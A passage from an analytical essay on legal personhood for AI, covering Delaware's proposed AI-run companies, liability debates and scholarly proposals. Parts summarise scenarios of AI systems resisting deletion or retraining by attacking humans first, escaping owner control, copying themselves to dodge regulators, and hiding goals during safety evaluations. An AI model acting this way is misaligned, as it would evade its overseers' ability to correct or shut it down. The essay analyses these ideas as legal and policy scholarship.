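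### The liability critics

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports his concern that putting an AI agent in charge of a company could protect its owners and investors from liability for harmful acts. Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting state AI projects. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had told the Financial Times that the liability shield seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough.

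Comer's committee also complained of a lack of transparency, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft gives some grounds for this. Applications and reports to the sandbox committee would be exempt from public records requests, so a neighbour like the printer might not learn about the test until after the flood. Nobody could appeal to a court against the sandbox committee's decision to admit a company.

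Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, makes a more general argument about AI entities with limited liability, which Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises. He starts from the fact that they are cheap to create. Suppose Heron Holdings divides its buildings among four AICs and gives each the $250,000 minimum. Together they hold $1 million, which is more than the single company had. But the printer can recover only from the AIC that caused the flood, so it gets $250,000 instead of $600,000. Zucca concludes that capital requirements for each entity become ineffective, and he would combine the liability of all entities under common control.

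He also worries that many companies may use the same AI model. Ordinary accidents happen at different times, so an insurer can pay for one firm's flood from the premiums of a hundred others. But a defect in a shared model could flood a hundred buildings in one night. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If a shared defect has a one-in-300 chance of appearing each year, a rule like that may give companies almost no incentive to prevent it.

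A model's developer is best placed to find the defect, but Zucca calculates that under current rules the developer bears only a small part of the harm. He argues that developers should be liable for defects in their models, hold capital to pay for them, and bear nearly all the loss that the companies using the models cannot cover.

The Delaware draft partly addresses the first problem, because a committee must approve every AIC and would presumably notice four identical applications. It creates no duties for the model's developer, so it does not address the second problem, and the printer would have to rely on ordinary product liability law.

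### The sponsors' answer

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez reply that businesses will use autonomous agents whatever Delaware does, and that an AIC gives injured people a known company to sue, one with capital and records of what the agent did. The shield applies only to those in the sandbox who follow its rules. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect such businesses to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if the United States offers them no lawful place to operate. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee behind the proposal, told Spotlight Delaware that no clear party is currently held accountable when agents' transactions go wrong.

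Callahan's claim is doubtful in most cases. If Heron Holdings ran the agent itself, the printer could sue Heron Holdings and reach all its assets. Putting an AIC in between makes it clearer whom the printer should sue, but the AIC may have fewer assets than Heron Holdings.

The better defence is that owners can already do something similar. Zeberkiewicz compared an AIC to any other limited liability company, and Heron Holdings could form an ordinary one today, appoint a nominal manager and let the agent make the decisions. Delaware requires no minimum capital for an ordinary limited liability company, so the printer might be worse off dealing with one than with an AIC. Whether AICs would improve matters therefore depends heavily on how much capital Delaware requires them to have, which the draft leaves to the Secretary of State.

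That official would chair the committee that admits AICs, appoint two of its other voting members, and either run the sandbox or choose who does. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that the public case for the plan came from the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it. Patibanda-Sanchez has also called the prospect of a new kind of company "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Taxes and fees from companies already supply about a third of Delaware's budget. A high capital requirement would protect people like the printer, but it would also discourage the companies that pay those fees.

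## Do these precedents carry over to AI?

Delaware's draft bill would make a company the legal person and give no rights to the software that runs it. Some scholars would go further, while others think Delaware has already gone too far. Most supporters of legal status for AI rely on some version of this argument:

1. Lawmakers have made legal persons of companies, endowments and rivers to solve practical problems, without asking whether these things have inner experience.
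2. AI systems that act with little human supervision create a similar problem.
3. Personhood would solve it better than the alternatives.

History supports the first premise well, so the dispute is mostly about the other two.

### An AI as trustee

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American legal theorist Lawrence Solum imagined software gradually taking over the work of a trustee. Suppose a woman leaves £200,000 in trust for her grandson's education. At first, a human trustee uses a program to choose investments. Later the program also pays the school fees and prepares the tax returns, and the trustee only signs. Finally, another client asks to make the program the trustee and leave out the human, who charges a fee and might steal the money.

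Solum considered two main objections. The first was that a program that mismanaged the trust could not compensate the grandson, but Solum thought insurance could. The second was that the program might lack the judgment to deal with something the client had not foreseen, such as the boy leaving school to care for a sick parent. He proposed limiting such trustees to simple trusts or letting a human take over the hard decisions. He thought the main question was whether the program could do the job.

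Banks and trust companies have long served as trustees, so an AI's lack of a mind is no obstacle to its serving as one. But a trust company has its own capital and directors who may go to prison if they steal from the trust. Insurance can replace the capital, but not the directors' criminal liability. The third premise is also weak here, because the family already gets most of the benefit when the program does the work and a human signs. Leaving out the human saves a fee but removes the person the grandson could hold to account.

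### A flexible bundle

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat personhood as a "flexible bundle of obligations" that lawmakers can put together differently for different uses. Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) discusses two of their examples: an AI system that has escaped its owner's control and one whose owner has disappeared. In either case, a victim may have nobody to sue, so Leibo's team would let courts sanction the system itself.

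The law on ships is the closest precedent. A repair yard can have a freighter arrested when the owner is out of reach, which works because the freighter is in one port and somebody will buy it. An escaped program might be running on servers in five countries, and its code might fetch nothing at auction. A court could collect only if somebody had already set money aside for the program.

Treating personhood as a bundle of separable rights and duties fits the historical record, since legal systems have often granted some parts without the rest. But this separation can be harmful. In *United States v. Amy*, a federal court treated a slave as a person so that it could imprison her, although she had almost none of a person's rights. Imposing duties without rights does not wrong an AI system that has no interests, but if the system could suffer, a bundle designed for human convenience might put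 it in Amy's position. Leibo's team set consciousness aside so that lawmakers could address practical questions. That is reasonable for contracts, but it does not remove this risk.

Brensing, who runs the AGI Rights Project, proposes using ordinary company law to let an AI system run an operating company, which a human-controlled holding company would own. The holding company could veto the AI's decisions and shut it down. The operating company's articles would limit its purposes, ban work on weapons and require quarterly public reports. If a crime occurred, the AI's control would be suspended immediately. Brensing is developing a trial in Cyprus.

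Brensing rightly argues that companies became legal persons because this solved practical problems, and that nobody required them to be conscious. But the history of companies also undermines Brensing's claim that the holding company would bear ultimate liability. A company that owns another does not ordinarily owe its debts, just as Aron Salomon did not owe his company's. Brensing replies that courts can look behind a company used to evade legal obligations. Courts do so sparingly, however, and a victim would be safer with a written guarantee from the holding company.

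### Trade instead of conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over injuries would make humans safer, and that the law should therefore allow it. Their argument applies to systems that have goals their owners do not share, can anticipate what humans will do, and have some chance of escaping control but are not sure to win a fight with humans. It does not depend on whether these systems are conscious.

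Under present law, the owner of such a system may delete or retrain it. A system that expects this has a reason to attack first, and humans who expect an attack have a reason to shut the system down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which "attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the system down or retraining it. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

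| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true of humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and end up with 1,000, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

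One might try to prevent conflict between humans and AI by giving AI basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, while still letting companies make it work for them. Suppose that under this arrangement, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI does better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000. The result is a kind of peace in which the AI obeys and humans exploit it.

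Salib and Goldstein consider this peace fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to share when humans exploited an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Together they would need more than 4,000, so no division could satisfy both. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring protections that cost them money.

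Contracts work differently because both sides gain. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 1 if they do not trade and 3 if they do. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5, and the seller gets 0. The seller is equally tempted to take the money and keep the goods, so they make no deal. If a court will enforce the deal, cheating brings only 2, and both do better by keeping their word.

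No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AI promised not to destroy each other, because there might be nobody left to bring the suit. Salib and Goldstein instead expect huge numbers of small deals, such as trading computing time for a cancer drug, to make peace more valuable than conquest. Suppose each side gets 3,000 from peace and 5,000 from a surprise attack. If future trade added 2,500 to the value of peace, peace would be worth 5,500 to each side, more than a surprise attack.

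With these payoffs, trade removes the temptation to attack, but either side may still fear being attacked. An AI that expects humans to attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back, so each side needs some reason to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can help by giving both sides shared expectations about how each will act.

Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations already have contract rights, even though they also pursue goals of their own. This is good evidence that something without a mind can hold such rights. It is weaker evidence that the rights prevent conflict, because lawmakers gave them to companies to make business easier, and the people who run companies have their own reasons to avoid a war with everyone else. If AI became far more capable than people, it might also have little to buy from them. Salib and Goldstein answer that humans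 could still sell work that AI does better, as long as the AI's time is worth more on other tasks. That might keep people employed, but it does not guarantee a wage they could live on.

### A digital peculium

The lawyer Andrew Katz and the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo took as a model the fund that a Roman master let his slave manage. Suppose the owner of a lamp shop gives a purchasing program a fund of €10,000, which suppliers can check before they accept an order. The program orders €25,000 worth of lamps that the shop cannot sell. The supplier can claim the €10,000 but not the owner's other property. The program does not need to be a legal person for this to work, just as the slave did not.

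Roman law was harder on masters than this example suggests. An owner who puts software in charge of purchasing is much like a master who put a slave in charge of a shop, and that master's liability had no cap. Under that rule, the owner of the lamp shop would owe the full €25,000. Roman law also gave masters the option of surrendering the wrongdoer, but an owner who handed over one copy of a program would lose almost nothing.

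Chesterman notes that Pagallo described the peculium as a "proto-limited liability company". If that is right, the owner of the lamp shop can form a modern company and give it €10,000 instead. Chesterman also thinks that discarded slave law is a poor basis for a new legal status. Programs also differ from Roman slaves, who had a reason to build up their funds because some could buy their freedom. A program with no wishes of its own would gain nothing from having a fund. If a program did have wishes, its owner could still take the fund back, as a slave's owner could.

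### Empty defendants

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). A legal person is useful to a victim only if it can pay or a court can make it obey. But an AI person's creators would decide how much it owned and would gain by giving it very little. Personhood would therefore tend to protect manufacturers from the people their products hurt.

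Governments have also used a legal person this way. A group of states set up the International Tin Council to support the price of tin, and gave it legal personality. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held that the council's creditors could not recover the money from the member states, though the states later agreed to pay part of it.

Chesterman, who had made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), accepts that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but he thinks that none has to and that all should refrain for now. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured cyclist to sue the car, which might own nothing. Businesses don't need the change either, since American law already recognises contracts that software makes on a person's behalf.

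Brensing replies that this is an objection to badly designed personhood, and that lawmakers could require capital and human oversight. That is a good answer in principle, but the capital might have to be very large. Claudio Zucca, whose work Legal Theory Blog summarises, compares AI developers to lenders who package loans and sell them to investors. Such lenders must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk, so they have a reason to check the loans. Zucca would leave developers with nearly all of the unpaid losses.

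Lawmakers can also close part of the gap without creating a new legal person. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes a California law, in force since January 2026, under which people who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defense that it caused the harm on its own. This helps victims who can find the developer or user, but not in the case of Leibo's orphaned system, which remains the better argument for a fund that a court can seize.

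Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, agree that corporate rights are the best analogy for robot rights, but they treat the analogy as an argument against robot rights because, in their view, corporate rights have mainly given capital more political power at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. The American decisions on election spending partly support this view. But the NAACP used its rights as an organisation to protect its members from violence, so the effect depends heavily on which right is granted and who uses it.

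### Companies with nobody to jail

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about claiming a bereavement discount. When he sued, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the case and argues that responsibility for companies always ultimately rests with identifiable humans. Because a court cannot jail an AI system, someone else has to be held responsible for it.

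Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, ask what would happen if that tie broke. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. They use the term "machine corporation" for a company run by AI without humans. Markovic describes their scenario, in which thousands of these companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in Europe and the United States. When regulators pursue one company, the group files lawsuits, moves the money to sister companies and registers new ones.

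Suppose an illegal scheme would bring in $10 million, with a one-in-five chance of a $30 million fine. The average fine would be $6 million, so the scheme would be profitable on average. Unlike a machine corporation, a human director would also have to consider prison. The government could raise the fine above $50 million, but this would deter the company only if it had that much to lose.

Human-run companies already cause some of this trouble. They often pay fines without anyone going to prison, and in *Bank of New England* the bank could be guilty even if no single employee knew all the relevant facts. Machine corporations would make the problem worse. According to Markovic, prosecutors might have to look for intent in millions or billions of documents recording an AI's reasoning, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find hard to read.

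In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel writes that an AI running a company would inherit all the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. But running a company does not give the manager its rights, just as a human chief executive does not come to own its factories. Hoel is still right about the practical effect, since whoever directs the spending has the influence. American judges who derive a company's rights from its members would find no rights to protect in a company without human members or owners, though judges who protect speech for the sake of listeners might still protect its advertisements.

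Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who actually controls it. They would also register AI agents under a human supervisor and ban AI reasoning that people cannot read. They say they do not know how to stop people from taking money to pose as the human in charge. The problem of nominal members dates back at least to Salomon's company, where six relatives held shares to meet the legal minimum number of members.

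They also argue that almost any rights for AI would lead to more, because AI systems can argue for themselves. Brensing's plan gives them some reason to worry. It would put half the operating company's profits into research, legal work and political advocacy, which could include campaigning for the recognition of artificial entities.

We cannot tell from history whether this would happen. Married women gained property rights step by step until they had nearly full legal capacity, and American companies gained rights that few people expected in 1819. Chesterman likewise thinks legal personhood is rarely withdrawn once granted. But English judges stopped treating ships as defendants, India's Supreme Court suspended the personhood of the Ganges within months, and for centuries a woman lost most of her legal powers when she married.

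Hoel and Aguirre also say that Pope Innocent IV distinguished the rights of soulless institutions from those of human beings. But medieval lawyers used the idea that institutions lack souls mainly to decide whom the Church could excommunicate.

### Could an AI come of age?

Brensing compares graded legal status for AI to the ages at which children gain different rights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly says in the document setting out Claude's intended character that it will aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. This is a company policy and gives Claude no legal rights.

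A child becomes a legal person at birth, a single event with witnesses. An AI model has no equally clear starting point, since a developer might finish training it in March, release it in May and run a million copies by June. Lawmakers could choose any of these dates or require registration, as they do for companies. Registration would work well enough for contracts, but it would be a strange way to decide when something first deserves protection for its own sake.

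The law's treatment of children also assumes that the same individual will grow up. Trustees hold a child's house for her because they expect her to take it over. Developers often improve AI by replacing one model with another, so the system that proves trustworthy may not be the one that gets the extra powers. Systems with lasting memories would fit the comparison with children better.

Another difficulty is that a test of ability may not show whether an AI system is safe. A doctor applying the *Gillick* test asks whether a girl understands her treatment. An AI system might understand a contract better than any lawyer and still be dangerous because of its goals. It might also behave well only while someone is testing it. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models hid their goals during safety evaluations. Children sometimes deceive adults too, but a doctor does not usually have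 to wonder whether a patient has learned to pass the test.

The comparison is weakest for the guardian. English law gives parents authority over a child so that they can look after her. A company that owns an AI system can profit from its work, copy it and delete it, so it is more like a Roman master than a parent. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that anyone who created an AI with humanlike moral status would owe it special duties, somewhat as parents do. If so, a court could appoint an independent representative, as the Privy Council proposed for the idol in Calcutta. The representative would first have to find out what was good for the AI.

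Children also receive the parts of personhood in a different order from the one proposed for AI. A newborn has legal protection and can own property long before she can sign a contract. Brensing, like Salib and Goldstein, would begin with contracts and business, the powers that a child gains last. That order makes sense if the purpose is to help humans deal with AI, but then it treats AI like a new company rather than a child.

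### Counting copies

Suppose an AI trader called Juniper borrows £1 million and loses it, and someone then copies Juniper onto nine more servers. All ten versions remember taking out the loan. If only the original owes the money, Juniper can earn new money through the copies and leave the lender with a debtor that has nothing. If each of the ten owes £100,000, the lender must collect from ten debtors, some of which may have nothing. If each owes the whole debt, a copy that has just started work may lose everything it earns.

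Company law can avoid this problem by attaching the debt to a registered entity with its own assets, whoever or whatever runs it. That entity still owes the debt if the software is copied, and if two such entities merge, the surviving one can take on both sets of debts. This works because nobody needs to know whether Juniper and its copies are the same individual, though Zucca's problem of thinly funded companies would remain.

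Punishment is harder to carry over to AI. If Juniper commits fraud and a court has it deleted, nine copies may keep running. A copy made before the fraud did nothing wrong, though it might have done the same in Juniper's place. A copy made afterwards remembers committing the fraud but did not exist at the time. Retraining all ten instead might prevent another fraud, but that is more like recalling a faulty product than punishing an offender. A long suspension might not work as punishment either, because Juniper would presumably experience nothing while switched off and could resume where it stopped.

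Voting is the clearest case, because an AI that had one vote per copy could win any election in a town with 10,000 voters by making 10,001 copies. Hoel gives this as a reason to refuse AI the vote. Limiting each model to one vote would not help much, since a developer could change each copy slightly and call it a new model. The man in Newark, Delaware, who voted 31 times through his companies multiplied his votes in a similar way, though more slowly. Governments generally avoid the problem by giving the vote only to human beings.

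Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate would behave as a single decision-maker. This is useful for predicting a conflict but would be less useful to a judge, because copies given different work and memories may stop agreeing, and there is no clear point at which one party becomes two.

### Rights for the AI's own sake

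Most of the arguments so far have been about what people would gain. Alexander and colleagues distinguish legal status granted for such benefits from the status human beings have. They say the law creates fictional persons, such as companies, but merely recognises natural persons, whose rights rest on facts about what they are. They consider the two categories mutually exclusive.

New Zealand's statute defines the legal person as the Whanganui River itself, whereas Alexander and colleagues say that when a river becomes a legal person, the person is really an organisation of people connected with it. The Crown also acknowledged a relationship that the river's people say existed long before the Act, so the statute recognised that relationship as well as creating a new legal status.

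The distinction is still useful for deciding what a government may do to an AI. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) respond to critics who fear that rights would stop people from shutting down a dangerous system. They see no such problem for AI with corporate status, because a state can dissolve a company. But dissolving a company does not switch off the software that ran it, which could immediately start managing another company. A lesser problem is that *Dartmouth College* limited what a state could do to a corporation it had chartered, though states soon reserved wider powers.

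Alexander and Simon's main argument concerns AI systems that might one day count as natural persons. They do not think current language models qualify, and they do not recommend building systems that would. They assume such a system would have a right to go on existing. A kill switch would destroy it, whereas an off-switch would suspend it and save its state and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. To protect the public, governments already restrict people's liberty through quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial. Alexander and Simon conclude that American law could justify requiring an off-switch, with regular safety reviews, on similar grounds.

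The argument shows that a system can have rights and still be suspended. But suspension is harmless only if someone eventually switches the system back on. Unlike a detained patient, who can ask for a lawyer, a suspended program cannot object when its review is years late. It would need a representative with the power to go to court and the money to keep its files safe. If the reviewers never found it safe enough to restart, suspending it would have much the same effect as deleting it.

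*Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI far stronger protection. It argues that AI agents need a right to be free from any interference they have not consented to, because systems that people control by force will learn to fake agreement and plot against them. It compares AI owners to slaveholders, who argued that enslaved people were their property. The comparison is fair in that owning something does not prove it has no claim to rights, but it does not show that AI has such a claim. Frederick Douglass could point out that slaveholders already treated enslaved people as responsible human beings, whereas people sincerely disagree about what an AI system is. The proposed right is also broader than any human right, since even a free adult can be forced into quarantine.

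### The question of inner experience

Hoel and Aguirre think nobody can justify human-like rights for AI without asking about consciousness. They argue that natural personhood requires a unified stream of experience that lasts over time, includes good and bad feelings, and belongs to a particular self. They consider current AI unlikely to be conscious, and they argue that even a conscious system would lack a single self to hold the rights if it ran as a swarm of copies. They recommend building AI in ways that make consciousness as unlikely as possible. Engineers would still have to ask about consciousness, because they would need some idea of what produces it to prevent it.

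Brensing argues from precaution that wrongly denying moral status to a being that can suffer is worse than wrongly granting it. This argument still depends on consciousness, because it has force only if there is a real chance that the system can suffer. Granting rights as a precaution could also do harm if those rights make a dangerous system harder to stop. In *Humanlike*, Schwitzgebel expects that within five to thirty years people will create AI systems that might or might not deserve humanlike rights. He would rather people create as few such systems as possible.

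Rights could also be based on goals instead of feelings. Some philosophers hold that a being's life goes well when it gets what it wants, and Salib and Goldstein note that goals are easier to infer from behaviour than consciousness is. But a chess program can be said to want to win, and few people think it is wrong to switch one off during a game. A goal-based account must therefore explain which goals matter morally, and the most obvious answer is those of a being that cares how things turn out.

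The last argument is that treating AI as a natural person may be the only way to secure its cooperation. Alexander and Simon suggest that in life-or-death conflicts, a capable AI might trust only rights that no government could take away. This argument avoids the question of inner experience, but only by again basing the rights on their usefulness to humans. If there were an easier way to secure cooperation, the reason for granting them would disappear.

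Judges usually protect human beings for being human, without having to decide whether they can feel. Florida's Supreme Court did not need to know whether Theresa Pearson could feel pain. The question doesn't arise for rivers because people with claims of their own speak for them. An AI that sought rights for its own sake could not rely on being human, so its position would be closer to an octopus's. The scientists who advised the British government could at least watch whether an injured octopus avoided the place where it had been hurt. But a program that has learned from human writing how people describe pain can produce the same words whether or not it feels anything.
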